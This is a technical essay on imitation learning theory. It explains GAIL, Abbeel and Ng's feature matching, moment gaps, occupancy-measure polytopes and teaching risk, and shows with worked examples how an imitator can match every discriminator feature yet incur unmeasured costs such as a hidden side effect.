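# Harms an imitation learner can cause while matching every feature its discriminator tests

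## What does an imitation guarantee promise, and for which costs?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from recordings of a demonstrator, who may be a person driving a car or another program that already performs the task well. Training produces an imitator, a rule for acting that copies the demonstrator's behaviour. Engineers use such methods when good behaviour is easier to show than to define. Driving is the standard example. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) listed some of the things a driver trades off, including following distance, distance from pedestrians, speed, a slight preference for the middle lane and a reluctance to change lanes too often. They wrote that they could drive competently but could not confidently state how to weigh these things against each other.

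Several imitation methods carry a mathematical guarantee. Roughly, an imitator that matches the demonstrator on a chosen set of measurements will do about as well at the task, even though nobody wrote down the task's objective. The guarantee holds only if the objective can be built from those measurements. Otherwise, an imitator may match the demonstrator on every measurement and still cause harm that none of them captures.

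### States, policies and costs

Theorists usually describe the task as a Markov decision process. At each time step the world is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A policy assigns a probability to each action in every state. Every state-action pair has a cost c(s,a). A reward is a cost with the sign reversed, and papers use either. A discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, multiplies the cost at step t by γ^t, so that later costs count for less. The weights add up to 1/(1−γ), which is called the effective horizon. With γ = 0.99 they add up to 100, the same total as 100 undiscounted steps.

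The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted share of time it spends on each state-action pair:

ρ(s,a) = (1−γ) · Σ_t γ^t · Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a)

The factor (1−γ) makes the shares sum to one. The expected total cost of a policy is then an inner product, cost times share of time, scaled back up by the horizon:

J = 1/(1−γ) · Σ ρ(s,a) · c(s,a), summed over all pairs

*Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2020) gives a small example in which an agent starts in state s0 and moves to either s1 or s2, where it stays forever. It earns a reward of 1 per step in s1 and loses 1 per step in s2. The demonstrator chooses s1 with probability 0.9, and the imitator with probability 0.85. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the demonstrator's shares of time in s0, s1 and s2 are 0.01, 0.891 and 0.099, and the imitator's are 0.01, 0.8415 and 0.1485. The demonstrator's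 value (its expected total discounted reward) is 79.2 and the imitator's is 69.3, a gap of 9.9.

Since J depends on the policy only through ρ, an imitator with exactly the demonstrator's occupancy measure has the same expected cost under any cost function. Practical methods do not achieve this exact match and test only for a weaker condition.

### Matching a list of features

Abbeel and Ng's method starts from a list of k features, functions that assign each state a number between 0 and 1. In the driving case, one feature might record whether the car has just collided with another, and a second whether it is in the middle lane. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of these features, with unknown weights whose absolute values add up to at most one. A feature's moment is its average under a policy's occupancy measure. Abbeel and Ng use the discounted total instead, which they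 call a feature expectation and which equals the moment times 1/(1−γ). Under their assumption, a policy's value is the weight vector times the vector of feature expectations, so two policies with equal feature expectations have equal value whatever the weights are. If their feature expectation vectors are within distance ε of each other, their values differ by at most ε.

The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy and builds a list of policies. In each round, it finds the weight vector, of length at most one, under which the demonstrator outscores every policy on the list by the widest margin. If that margin is ε or less, the algorithm stops. Otherwise it uses ordinary reinforcement learning (trial-and-error optimisation of a given reward) to find the best policy for those weights, adds it to the list, and repeats the search. Abbeel and Ng prove that the algorithm stops after a number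 of rounds of order k/((1−γ)²ε²), up to a logarithmic factor. One can then mix the policies on the list, drawing one at random at the start of each run, so that the mixture's feature expectations are within ε of the demonstrator's.

The weights that the search produces need not resemble the demonstrator's real objective, because the guarantee depends only on the matching. The mixture matches only averages, so no single run has to look like anything the demonstrator would do.

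Their gridworld experiments also met the assumption by construction. They divided a 128 by 128 grid into 64 blocks, gave the learner one feature per block, and drew the hidden reward as a weighted sum of those features. The results therefore show how quickly and from how little data the method matches a reward inside the span of the features, but provide no evidence about a reward outside it.

### From a list to a discriminator

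Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the same algorithm as a game between two programs. One searches for a classifier that separates the demonstrator from every strategy tried so far, and the other searches for a new strategy that the classifier will label as the demonstrator's. On this view, Abbeel and Ng's reward function is a test for distinguishing the demonstrator from the learner's strategies.

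Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, turned that game into the method now known by the initials GAIL. They borrowed the design from generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces images while a second is trained to tell them from real ones. In GAIL the first network is the policy. The second, the discriminator D, takes a state-action pair and outputs a number between 0 and 1, high if the pair looks like the imitator's and low if it looks like the demonstrator's. Training alternates between them over a single objective:

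E_im[log D(s,a)] + E_dem[log(1 − D(s,a))]

Here E_im and E_dem are averages over the imitator's and the demonstrator's behaviour. (Ho and Ermon leave out the factor (1−γ), so their occupancy measure sums to the horizon.) Each round takes a step on the discriminator to raise the objective, then a step on the policy to lower it, using reinforcement learning with log D as the cost. The new policy is then run to collect data for the next round.

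If D could be any function, the best achievable score would equal, up to a constant, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, which is zero only when they coincide. The ideal version of GAIL therefore matches the expert's occupancy measure exactly. The version that Ho and Ermon ran used a discriminator with two hidden layers of 100 units each, trained on a finite set of recordings, so it can detect only the differences that such a network can represent. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026), a paper on imitation with several agents, includes this limit in its restatement of GAIL, where the expressive power of the models restricts both the set of costs and the set of policies.

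On nine simulated control tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance, and on a humanoid walking task it equalled the demonstrator at every dataset size tried. Two older methods with linear cost classes did worse on Ant, a four-legged walker, than a policy that picks actions at random. Ho and Ermon had already explained that narrow classes can fail because, if the true cost lies outside the class, an imitator that does at least as well as the demonstrator on every cost in the class may still behave quite differently. The comparison held the policy network and the amount of practice fixed, so the narrow class is a plausible cause of the failure on Ant, though the training signals also differed in other ways. The percentages measure performance only on each task's one built-in cost function, so an imitator could score 100% and still differ from the demonstrator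 in any way that doesn't affect that cost.

### The moment gap, and a guarantee in three lines

Feature lists and discriminator networks fit one definition. Call the set of available test functions the discriminator class. The moment gap between demonstrator and imitator is the largest difference in average value that any function in the class shows:

gap = max over f in the class of ( E_dem[f] − E_im[f] )

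From here on, these averages are taken under the normalised occupancy measure. Assume that the class contains −f whenever it contains f, so that differences in either direction count. Xu and colleagues call the resulting gap the neural network distance when the class consists of networks, and statisticians call the general form an integral probability metric. What the gap measures depends on the class. If the class consists of all weighted sums of features whose weight vector has length at most one, the gap is the Euclidean distance between the two vectors of moments. If it consists of every function bounded between −1 and 1, the gap is twice the total variation distance (the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event), so a gap of zero means the occupancy measures are identical. GAIL's logarithmic objective is not a moment gap, but Xu and colleagues analyse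 the gap in its place because a discriminator of limited capacity does not attain the ideal divergence.

Now suppose the true cost is a weighted sum of functions in the class plus a constant: c = w₀ + w₁f₁ + … + wₙfₙ. The constant cancels, since both occupancy measures sum to one. What remains is

J_im − J_dem = 1/(1−γ) · Σᵢ wᵢ · (E_im[fᵢ] − E_dem[fᵢ])

≤ 1/(1−γ) · Σᵢ |wᵢ| · |E_im[fᵢ] − E_dem[fᵢ]|

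≤ 1/(1−γ) · (Σᵢ |wᵢ|) · gap

The first line is the definition of expected cost, the second takes absolute values, and the third holds because no function in the class has a difference larger than the gap. In the three-state example, suppose the class contains the indicator functions of s1 and s2 and their negatives. The moment gap is 0.891 − 0.8415 = 0.0495. The reward weights are 1 and −1, so their absolute values sum to 2. The bound is therefore 100 × 2 × 0.0495 = 9.9, which equals the true difference, so the inequality cannot be improved in general.

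### What Xu, Li and Yu prove

The derivation takes the moment gap as known. In practice one sees a finite sample of behaviour, and training stops short of the optimum. Theorem 2 of Xu and colleagues accounts for both. Its condition is that the true reward r lies in the linear span of the discriminator class, meaning that it is a weighted sum of functions in the class plus a constant. Many sets of weights may do the job; the smallest achievable sum of absolute weights is what they call the compatible coefficient, written ‖r‖. Then, with probability at least 1−δ,

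V_dem − V_im ≤ ‖r‖/(1−γ) · (approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error)

where V is a policy's value. The approximation error is the moment gap that remains, on the sampled data, for the best policy in the imitator's policy class. The estimation error comes from having only m sampled state-action pairs; it grows with the richness of the discriminator class and shrinks as m grows. The optimisation error is the amount by which training missed the best policy available.

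The theorem implies a trade-off in choosing the discriminator class. A small class needs less data, but expressing the reward in it may require large weights or be impossible. A richer class lowers the coefficient but needs more data. The bound grows linearly with the horizon, 1/(1−γ), while the corresponding bound for behavioural cloning, which uses supervised learning to copy the demonstrator's action in each state, grows with the horizon squared. At γ = 0.99, these factors are 100 and 10,000. The behavioural cloning factor is larger because one early mistake can carry the imitator into states the recordings never covered, where it makes further mistakes.

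The theorem's numerical bounds are loose. Xu and colleagues trained on three recorded runs of 1,000 steps each. With that much data, for functions bounded by one and a 5% chance of failure, one part of the estimation error, 12·√(log(2/δ)/m), is already about 0.42, while the largest possible moment gap for such functions is 2. At γ = 0.999, the horizon multiplies that error by a thousand. Yet at that discount factor GAIL recovered roughly 98%, 92% and 81% of the demonstrator's value on their three locomotion tasks, compared with 18%, 32% and 13% for behavioural cloning. The theorem is more useful for showing which quantities matter, including the condition on the reward.

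Xu and colleagues illustrate this danger with an extreme case in which the discriminator class contains only constant functions. A constant has the same average under every policy, so the moment gap is zero for every imitator, even when the difference in value is large. In the three-state world, an imitator that always chooses the bad action has a value of −99 against the demonstrator's 79.2, a shortfall of 178.2, yet its moment gap is zero. This result is consistent with Theorem 2, which does not apply because the reward is not constant and so lies outside the span. Nobody would build such a discriminator on purpose, but a gap of zero does not by itself distinguish this case from a genuine match. Telling them apart requires knowing the class and something about the reward.

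### The same condition across methods

*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives reason to think that this extends beyond GAIL and beyond one proof. The paper sorts imitation methods by the kind of moment they match. Some methods match rewards directly, while others match Q-values, where the Q-value of an action is the expected total reward from taking it now and following a given policy afterwards. The analysis uses runs of T steps with no discounting, and ε is the error left in the matching.

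| Moments matched | Where the comparison happens | What the learner needs | Examples | Worst-case shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | along the imitator's own runs | access to the environment | GAIL, Abbeel and Ng's method | order εT |
| Off-policy Q-value | at states in the recordings | recordings only | behavioural cloning | order εT² |
| On-policy Q-value | at states the imitator visits | the environment and a demonstrator who answers queries | DAgger | order εHT |

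H is roughly the number of steps the demonstrator needs to recover from an arbitrary mistake. The three rows differ in the data and other resources they require and in how errors build up over time, but their proofs share a step. Swamy and colleagues replace the unknown true reward, or the Q-function it induces, with the worst function in the class, which gives the learner something it can compute. This replacement is valid only if the class contains the true function.

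Later work still assumes that the reward class contains the true reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) states this assumption explicitly, along with the assumption that the policy class contains the demonstrator's policy, and mentions the alternative only in a footnote. The proofs in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) also bound the estimation error under the true reward using a maximum over a reward class. But *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) proves that even when the class contains only the true reward, the learner still needs data from rare decision states.

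The early literature has only one short remark on rewards outside the class. Abbeel and Ng note that performance degrades gracefully, by an amount on the order of the largest value the unexplained part of the reward takes at any state. This is reassuring when the unexplained part is small everywhere, but much less so when it represents a crash, a spill or an injury, which may be rare but very harmful. By the usual convention, a reward outside the class has an infinite compatible coefficient, so the inequality in Theorem 2 gives no bound, even when the moment gap is zero. This leaves open how large a perfectly matched imitator's expected cost can be when the discriminator class cannot express that cost.

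## When do matched features leave a cost undetermined, and by how much?

Suppose an imitator matches every feature moment exactly, with no sampling error and no unfinished training. To find out how much harm it can still do, write the true cost as a weighted sum of the features plus a remainder u:

c(s,a) = w₀ + w₁f₁(s,a) + … + wₖfₖ(s,a) + u(s,a)

Such a split always exists, because u takes up whatever the features miss. The constant cancels, as in the earlier derivation, and each feature has the same average under both policies. That leaves

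J_im − J_dem = 1/(1−γ) · (E_im[u] − E_dem[u])

When the features match, the remainder u, or orthogonal cost, accounts for the entire difference in expected cost between the imitator and the demonstrator. This holds however the cost is split between the weighted sum of features and u. For example, moving 3f₁ from the weighted sum into u adds the same amount to E_im[u] and E_dem[u], so their difference stays the same. The split that makes the largest absolute value of u as small as possible therefore gives the tightest form of Abbeel and Ng's remark about graceful degradation.

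*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) also splits the reward into a combination of features and an error function, in a theorem about when a learner can outperform its demonstrator. The theorem measures the error function by its largest absolute value over all states, which suits an approximation error that is small everywhere. Other work assumes the error is zero. *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) does this even for a learner that receives only feature vectors from the demonstrator, such as one that learns to drive from a video showing the car's movements but not the driver's actions.

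### What "unbounded" can mean

Multiplying u by a thousand makes the difference in expected cost a thousand times larger, but it doesn't change the recordings, the moments or the trained imitator, because training never evaluates u. So if the two occupancy measures differ at all, then for any number there is a cost under which the imitator is worse by more than that number. Matching therefore places no limit on harm when the guarantee has to cover every conceivable cost. An actual cost has a fixed size, so this does not imply that any actual harm is large.

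Once the size is fixed, a limit returns. If the cost never exceeds C in absolute value, then

|E_im[c] − E_dem[c]| ≤ C · Σ |ρ_im(s,a) − ρ_dem(s,a)| = 2C · TV

where TV is the total variation distance between the occupancy measures. If the cost runs from 0 to C, as a pure harm would, the factor 2 drops out. The three-state example from the previous section attains the bound. The state shares of the demonstrator and the worst imitator are 0.891 apart in total variation, the reward is at most 1 in size, and the horizon is 100, so the bound is 2 × 0.891 × 100 = 178.2. That is exactly the shortfall.

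TV never exceeds 1, so the average cost per step can differ by at most 2C. The total difference can still grow with the length of the task, up to 2C/(1−γ), which is 200C at γ = 0.99 and 2,000C at γ = 0.999. It can also grow this way for costs inside the discriminator class. Swamy and colleagues prove a lower bound with a task called CLIFF, in which one wrong action traps the learner in a bad state for the rest of the run. An imitator that takes that action with probability ε loses about εT over T steps, even though the discriminator can penalise every one of those steps. Losses that grow without limit as T increases may therefore come from a small, steady difference per step.

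A third usage concerns ratios. *Active Third-Person Imitation Learning* (Klein, Weinberger and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner that watches the demonstrator from several viewpoints. It proves that when the reward is not linear in the features, the relative loss can be unbounded even if the learner matches the features perfectly from every viewpoint. In the paper's example, an agent chooses once between left and right. Going left leads with equal probability to a state with features (f₁, f₂) = (1,1) or (0,0), and going right leads with equal probability to (1,0) or (0,1). The reward is 1 if both features equal 1 and 0 otherwise, and each viewpoint shows only one feature. Each feature equals 1 half the time whichever way the agent goes. A demonstrator who goes left earns 0.5 on average and an imitator who goes right earns 0, so the ratio is infinite although the difference is 0.5. The orthogonal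 cost comes from the product f₁f₂, which no weighted sum of f₁ and f₂ can reproduce.

When the maximum size of a cost is known, the harm depends on how much the imitator's occupancy measure can differ from the demonstrator's while matching it on every moment.

### Counting the directions that stay free

An occupancy measure is a list of |S||A| numbers, one for each pair of a state and an action, but not every list will do. The time spent in a state has to come from somewhere: either the run started there or the agent arrived from another pair. With μ(s′) for the probability of starting in s′ and P(s′|s,a) for the transition probabilities, this gives one equation per state:

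Σ_a ρ(s′,a) = (1−γ)·μ(s′) + γ · Σ_{s,a} P(s′|s,a)·ρ(s,a)

These are the flow constraints. Summing them over all states gives Σρ = 1, so they already include the normalisation. Subtracting |S| equations from |S||A| unknowns leaves |S|(|A|−1) dimensions. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) shows that the occupancy measures form a polytope, a flat-sided solid in many dimensions, whose corners all belong to deterministic policies. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that the dimension is exactly |S|(|A|−1) whenever every state is reachable. It also proves that policies taking every action with positive probability in every state fill an open region of this space. From such a policy, a small enough step in any of the |S|(|A|−1) directions gives another policy's occupancy measure.

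If the demonstrator lies in the interior of the polytope and there are k < |S|(|A|−1) features, some imitator matches every feature exactly but does worse than the demonstrator under some cost. Matching each feature adds one linear equation, so at least |S|(|A|−1) − k dimensions remain. We can therefore move a short distance t from the demonstrator's occupancy measure ρ_dem, in some direction d, without changing any feature moment or leaving the polytope. The new point, ρ = ρ_dem + t·d, is the occupancy measure of a real policy, which we recover by dividing ρ(s,a) by the total for state s. If the cost of each state-action pair is d(s,a), this policy's average cost exceeds the demonstrator's by t · Σ d(s,a)², which is positive.

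Even in toy problems, matching the features can leave most dimensions of behavior unconstrained. For a grid of 20 by 20 cells with four actions in each, the set of possible occupancy measures has 1,200 dimensions. If the features record which of 100 small blocks the agent is in, matching them leaves at least 1,100 of those dimensions unconstrained.

Few demonstrators take every action in every state (a good driver never steers into a wall), but the argument needs only a weaker condition. Each state the demonstrator visits contributes the number of actions it sometimes takes there, minus one. If these contributions add up to more than k, some imitator matches all k moments and never takes an action the demonstrator would not have taken in the same state, yet has a different occupancy measure. This imitator differs from the demonstrator only in how often it takes each action in each state,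 so any harm must come from those frequencies, for example from overtaking on a narrow road every day when the demonstrator did so once a month.

### When the demonstrator is the unique optimum

Matching the features can determine every cost when the demonstrator's occupancy measure is a corner of the polytope. Suppose g is a weighted sum of the features, and the demonstrator's occupancy measure is the only one that minimises the average of g. An imitator that matches the features has the same average of g, so it must have the same occupancy measure and therefore the same average for every other cost. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) defines the set of occupancy measures that are optimal for a given reward. In those terms, the set for the reward −g must have exactly one member.

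The function g need not be the true cost or the one an algorithm recovers, because the exception requires only that the demonstrator be strictly best for some cost in the span. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that many weight vectors usually lead to imitators with the same feature moments.

The result survives small errors. Let Δ be the difference in average g between the demonstrator's corner and the next-best corner, and let the imitator's average of g exceed the demonstrator's by ε. Like every point of the polytope, the imitator's occupancy measure is a mixture of corners. Write λ for the total weight on corners other than the demonstrator's. Each of those corners is worse by at least Δ, so

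ε ≥ λ · Δ, and therefore TV ≤ λ ≤ ε/Δ

The first inequality in the second half holds because a mixture with weight 1−λ on the demonstrator's corner is within λ of that corner in total variation. If the cost has absolute value at most C, the expected total costs then differ by at most 2Cε/(Δ(1−γ)).

In the three-state world with one action in each of the two final states, suppose the demonstrator always chooses the good state. The only feature is the indicator of that state. Its average is 0.99 at the demonstrator's corner and 0 at the other, so Δ = 0.99. An imitator that chooses the good state 95% of the time has an average of 0.9405, so ε = 0.0495. The bound and the true distance over state-action pairs are both 0.05.

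The guarantee fails under a small change, in which the good state has two actions that both keep the agent there, for example one with the engine running and one with it switched off. The indicator has the same average whichever action the agent takes, so the demonstrator is no longer the unique optimum, Δ is zero, and the imitator may leave the engine running forever.

Large tasks have a milder version of the same problem. They can have up to |A| to the power |S| corners, and Δ cannot exceed the smallest excess in g from a single change of action. If some deviation has almost no excess in g, the bound ε/Δ is uninformative unless ε is even smaller than that excess. The bound is also pessimistic, since it treats every other corner as completely different from the demonstrator's. A tighter bound replaces 1/Δ with the largest value, over all other corners, of the corner's distance from the demonstrator's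 divided by its excess in g. A deviation with a small excess in g then loosens the bound only a little if it is short-lived, but still loosens it a lot if it changes most of the run.

### The worst case as a linear program

Many demonstrators are neither in the interior nor the unique optimum of any visible cost. For these one can compute the worst outcome directly, given the true cost. The variables are the entries of the imitator's occupancy measure ρ:

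maximise Σ c(s,a) · (ρ(s,a) − ρ_dem(s,a))

subject to the flow constraints, ρ(s,a) ≥ 0 for every pair, and Σ fᵢ(s,a)·ρ(s,a) = E_dem[fᵢ] for every feature

This is a linear program, so standard software can solve it for small problems. Dividing the optimum by 1−γ gives the largest possible J_im − J_dem. Without the feature constraints, it is the textbook program for finding an optimal policy, which Karwowski and colleagues take from Puterman's 1994 book on Markov decision processes. The program is for analysing a known cost c, since a learner that knew c would not need to imitate. If one knows only that the cost is at most C in absolute value, the worst case is 2C times the largest total variation distance within the matched set, and finding that distance is not a linear program.

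Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value. In *Efficient Planning in Large MDPs with Weak Linear Function Approximation* (2020), which sets out the textbook pair, one program has a value for each state as its variables and the other has occupancy measures. With the feature constraints added, the dual also acquires a weight wᵢ for each feature. It asks for weights and state values V(s) such that the function

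h(s,a) = Σᵢ wᵢfᵢ(s,a) + V(s) − γ · Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a)·V(s′)

is at least as large as c(s,a) at every pair, and among all such functions it picks the one with the smallest E_dem[h − c].

To see why this limits the harm, consider the average of h under an imitator that matches the features. The feature terms have the demonstrator's average because the moments agree. The terms in V average to (1−γ) · Σ μ(s)V(s) under every policy whatever, as one finds by multiplying each flow constraint by V(s′) and adding them up. So E_im[h] = E_dem[h]. Since c never exceeds h,

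E_im[c] − E_dem[c] ≤ E_im[h] − E_dem[c] = E_dem[h − c]

By linear programming duality, the best h makes this an equality. A perfectly matched imitator is therefore guaranteed to incur no more cost than the demonstrator exactly when some h is at least c everywhere and equals c at every pair the demonstrator visits. At other pairs, c may be lower than h, because an imitator that strays there lowers its cost.

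*Efficient Performance Bounds for Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) bases a learning method on a program of the same family. The program's variables are an occupancy measure and a maximum per-feature cost, and the dual variables are again feature weights and a value function. If the demonstrator is optimal, the true weights and value function solve the dual. The worst-case program keeps the constraints but fixes the true cost, which may lie outside the features.

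Adding V(s) − γV(s′) to a cost is called potential-based shaping, and the dual shows that it is harmless here. If the true cost equals a feature combination plus a shaping term, then h can equal c everywhere and the worst case is zero, even though the cost lies outside the span of the features. For example, let V be 10 in the good state of the three-state world and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 0.99. Choosing the good state then brings a cost of −9.9 at the first step and 0.1 at every later step. The later costs have a discounted sum of 0.1 × 99 = 9.9, so the total is zero, the same as for an agent that goes to the bad state. The constant w₀ is the special case in which V is the same in every state.

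According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the rewards that differ from a given one by shaping form a family of |S| dimensions. A cost over state-action pairs has |S||A| dimensions, so removing shaping leaves |S|(|A|−1), the figure *STARC* (2023) also gives. The features control at most k of these. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that two reward functions over state-action pairs give every policy the same expected total only if they differ by a shaping term whose potential averages zero over the starting states. For an interior demonstrator, exact matching therefore controls only feature combinations and shaping terms.

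The cancellation depends on the discount factor. If the harm accrues at a different rate from the γ used in training, a term in V remains, and matching the features does not necessarily control it.

### Teaching risk

The linear program needs a full description of the environment. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, give a cruder measure that needs only the true reward and the learner's features. They assume that the reward in state s is a weighted sum ⟨w*, φ(s)⟩ of true features φ(s), where the weight vector w* has length one. The demonstrator, whom they call the teacher, knows these features. The learner observes only Aφ(s), where the matrix A is its "worldview". A might keep only a few features or blend them.

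Some changes in the true features leave Aφ unchanged. The vectors v with Av = 0 make up the kernel of A. The teaching risk is the length of the part of w* that lies in this kernel, or equivalently

TR = max ⟨w*, v⟩ over all v in the kernel with length at most one

The teaching risk (TR) runs from 0, when the learner's features can express the reward, to 1, when they capture none of it. Let m(π) be a policy's vector of discounted feature totals, which Abbeel and Ng call feature expectations. If the learner matches the demonstrator exactly in its own features, the difference m(π_dem) − m(π_im) lies in the kernel of the learner's feature map, so the two policies' rewards differ by at most TR times the length of that difference.

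Theorem 1 of Haug and colleagues covers approximate matching. If the learner's mismatch, measured in its own features, is less than ε, then

|R(π_dem) − R(π_im)| < ε/σ(A) + TR · diam

Here R(π) is the expected discounted reward, diam is the largest distance between the feature totals of any two policies, and σ(A) is the smallest factor by which A rescales a vector perpendicular to the kernel. The proof splits the difference in feature totals into a visible part and a hidden part. The visible part has length at most ε/σ(A), and since w* has length one, it changes the reward by at most that amount. The hidden part has length at most diam and affects the reward only through the component of w* in the kernel, whose length is TR.

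Poor scaling affects the first term. If A records a feature at a hundredth of its true size, a mismatch of 0.01 in the learner's units can correspond to a true mismatch of 1. More training reduces this term but not the second, which remains even at ε = 0. Fixing the length of w* bounds the reward, but diam still depends on the horizon. When the features record only which state the agent is in, diam can be of order 1/(1−γ).

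Klein and colleagues extend the theorem to a learner with several viewpoints by stacking the viewpoints' matrices into one. If the stacked matrix has full rank, its kernel contains only the zero vector, so exact matching from all viewpoints guarantees equal performance for linear rewards.

Teaching risk does not depend on the environment's dynamics, so it can be high even when no harm is possible. Suppose there are five states, the learner registers only one of them, and the reward is the same in all five. Four-fifths of the squared length of w* then lies in the kernel, so the teaching risk is about 0.89. But every policy earns the same total reward, so the linear program returns zero.

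Haug and colleagues also prove that if the set of achievable feature totals has a smooth boundary, any positive teaching risk makes the truly optimal policy suboptimal under every reward the learner can express. The unique-optimum exception would then never apply to an optimal demonstrator when teaching risk is positive. But with finitely many states and actions, the achievable totals form a polytope, and a corner can be the unique optimum for many different rewards. A demonstrator who cares about hidden features may therefore also be the unique optimum of a visible cost. Under the same smoothness assumption, they also show that when the teaching risk is small, the truly optimal policy is at least near-optimal for some reward the learner can express.

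### Five cells in a row

The paper's main example has five cells in a row. Before w* is scaled to length one, their rewards are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 from left to right. The agent starts in a random cell and must move one cell left or right at every step, without stepping off either end. The learner's only feature records whether the agent is in the central cell. Since that cell has reward 0, w* lies entirely in the kernel, and the teaching risk is 1.

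An optimal demonstrator moves directly right and then alternates between cells 4 and 5. Its mirror image moves directly left and then alternates between cells 1 and 2. The comparison below uses a discount factor of 0.9.

| Starting cell | Demonstrator's total reward | Its discounted visits to the centre | Mirror image's total reward | Its discounted visits to the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.92 | 0.81 | −7.63 | 0 |
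| 2 | 5.47 | 0.90 | −7.37 | 0 |
| 3 | 6.63 | 1.00 | −6.63 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 7.37 | 0 | −5.47 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 7.63 | 0 | −3.92 | 0.81 |
| Average | 6.20 | 0.542 | −6.20 | 0.542 |

The two policies have exactly the same averages for the centre, so the learner has no basis for choosing between them. Haug and colleagues note that no other deterministic policies match. Mixtures of the two also match, so the imitator's expected reward may fall anywhere between −6.20 and 6.20. By symmetry, the mirror image is the worst policy in the environment, so removing the feature constraint from the linear program would not raise its optimum.

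In the table's units, the bound for exact matching here is about 13.12, close to the actual difference of 12.41.

The demonstrator's policy is a corner of the polytope, but that alone gives no protection. The policy averages 0.542 visits to the central cell, strictly between the minimum of 0.2 and the maximum of about 4.65 that any policy can achieve, so it looks suboptimal whether the learner assumes the cell is good or bad.

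Demonstrations of mediocre behaviour can leave less room for harm than demonstrations of the best behaviour. Suppose the demonstrator walks to the centre and then alternates between cells 3 and 4, which earns about 2.09. This policy visits the centre as often as possible, so it is optimal for a visible reward, but so is its mirror image. The imitator may end up with the mirror image and earn −2.09, which is still far better than −6.20.

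### How conservative is the bound?

Haug and colleagues also tested learners on random cases instead of constructed worst cases. They used a 20 by 20 gridworld divided into blocks of 2 by 2 cells, with one true feature for each of the 100 blocks and a randomly drawn reward vector. For every number of learner features from 1 to 100, they drew five random worldview matrices. Each learner ran a version of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm to match an optimal demonstrator on the learner's own features. They repeated the experiment at three discount factors and compared each learner's true performance with its teaching risk.

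The spread in performance narrowed as the teaching risk fell, which supports reading teaching risk as a measure of potential loss. But the theorem's bound was "overly conservative in general", since learners often did well, with little variation, at fairly high risk. Random worldviews make high risk common. If the random directions are uniform, the average squared teaching risk with ℓ learner features is 1 − ℓ/100, so even a learner with 90 features typically has a risk of about 0.32.

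The results were probably good because a random reward spreads its hidden part over many blocks, and the algorithm has no tendency towards the bad ones. The theorem has to allow for an imitator whose deviation points straight along the hidden part of the reward, as it nearly does in the five-cell example. Chance rarely produces that alignment in 100 dimensions. Optimisation pressure or a correlation in the environment might produce it, but the experiment deliberately excluded both.

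Less discounting lengthens the horizon, which enlarges diam and raises the worst-case bound, yet it made it easier for learners with a high teaching risk to perform well. Haug and colleagues explain that with heavy discounting an agent must reach good cells quickly and so has to know where they are, whereas a patient agent can do well by knowing the location of one distant good cell. That explanation fits tasks in which the hidden part of the reward offers many places worth finding. It is less reassuring when the hidden part is a single place to avoid, because an agent that knows one good destination may still pass through a bad cell on the way.

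## How can a side effect stay invisible to the discriminator?

In the five-cell world, the learner lacks four of the five features that determine its reward. But even a discriminator that receives nearly every input can miss a harm if it lacks the one input that records the harm.

### The hidden flag

Take any task, with states s, actions a and transition probabilities P(s′|s,a), and any demonstrator. For concreteness, suppose a robot arm is laying a table beside a shelf that holds a vase. Add one bit b to the state, which is 0 while the vase is intact and 1 once it has broken. Then split every action into two variants that move the gripper identically. In the careful variant (v = 0) the arm keeps its elbow tucked in. In the careless variant (v = 1) the elbow swings out and knocks the vase off the shelf. The bit follows the rule

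b′ = max(b, v)

so nothing ever turns it back to 0. The rest of the task stays as it was. The demonstrator always uses the careful variant, and the discriminator reads s and a but neither b nor v.

Now suppose an imitator chooses a with the demonstrator's probabilities and v by any rule. Both policies start from the same distribution over s. If the distributions over s agree at step t, so do the distributions over a. Since P(s′|s,a) does not depend on the flag or the variant, the distributions over s also agree at step t+1. By induction, whole visible runs have the same distribution under both policies, so every function of s and a has the same average and the moment gap is zero.

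Suppose a broken vase costs λ at every step. The demonstrator pays nothing. An imitator that swings its elbow out at once pays λ from the second step onwards, which comes to λγ/(1−γ), or 99λ at γ = 0.99. If it picks the careless variant with probability q at each step, independently, the vase is broken by step t with probability 1 − (1−q)^t, and

J_im − J_dem = λ · ( 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−q)) )

If one move in a hundred is careless, the difference is about 50λ, half the maximum. If one in a thousand is careless, it is 9λ. The difference is always proportional to λ. If the penalty λ applies only once, when the vase breaks, the difference cannot exceed λ, however long the task runs.

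A larger network does not help. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020), a review of work on driver models, recommends GAIL for driving because nothing suggests that human drivers' costs lie in a small class of functions. That is a good reason to prefer a neural network to a short feature list, but it concerns only how a discriminator combines its inputs. Extra layers add more functions of s and a, and here every such function has the same average under both policies. More recordings add nothing either, because they record the same variables. (Discriminators whose capacity is too small have a separate problem.)

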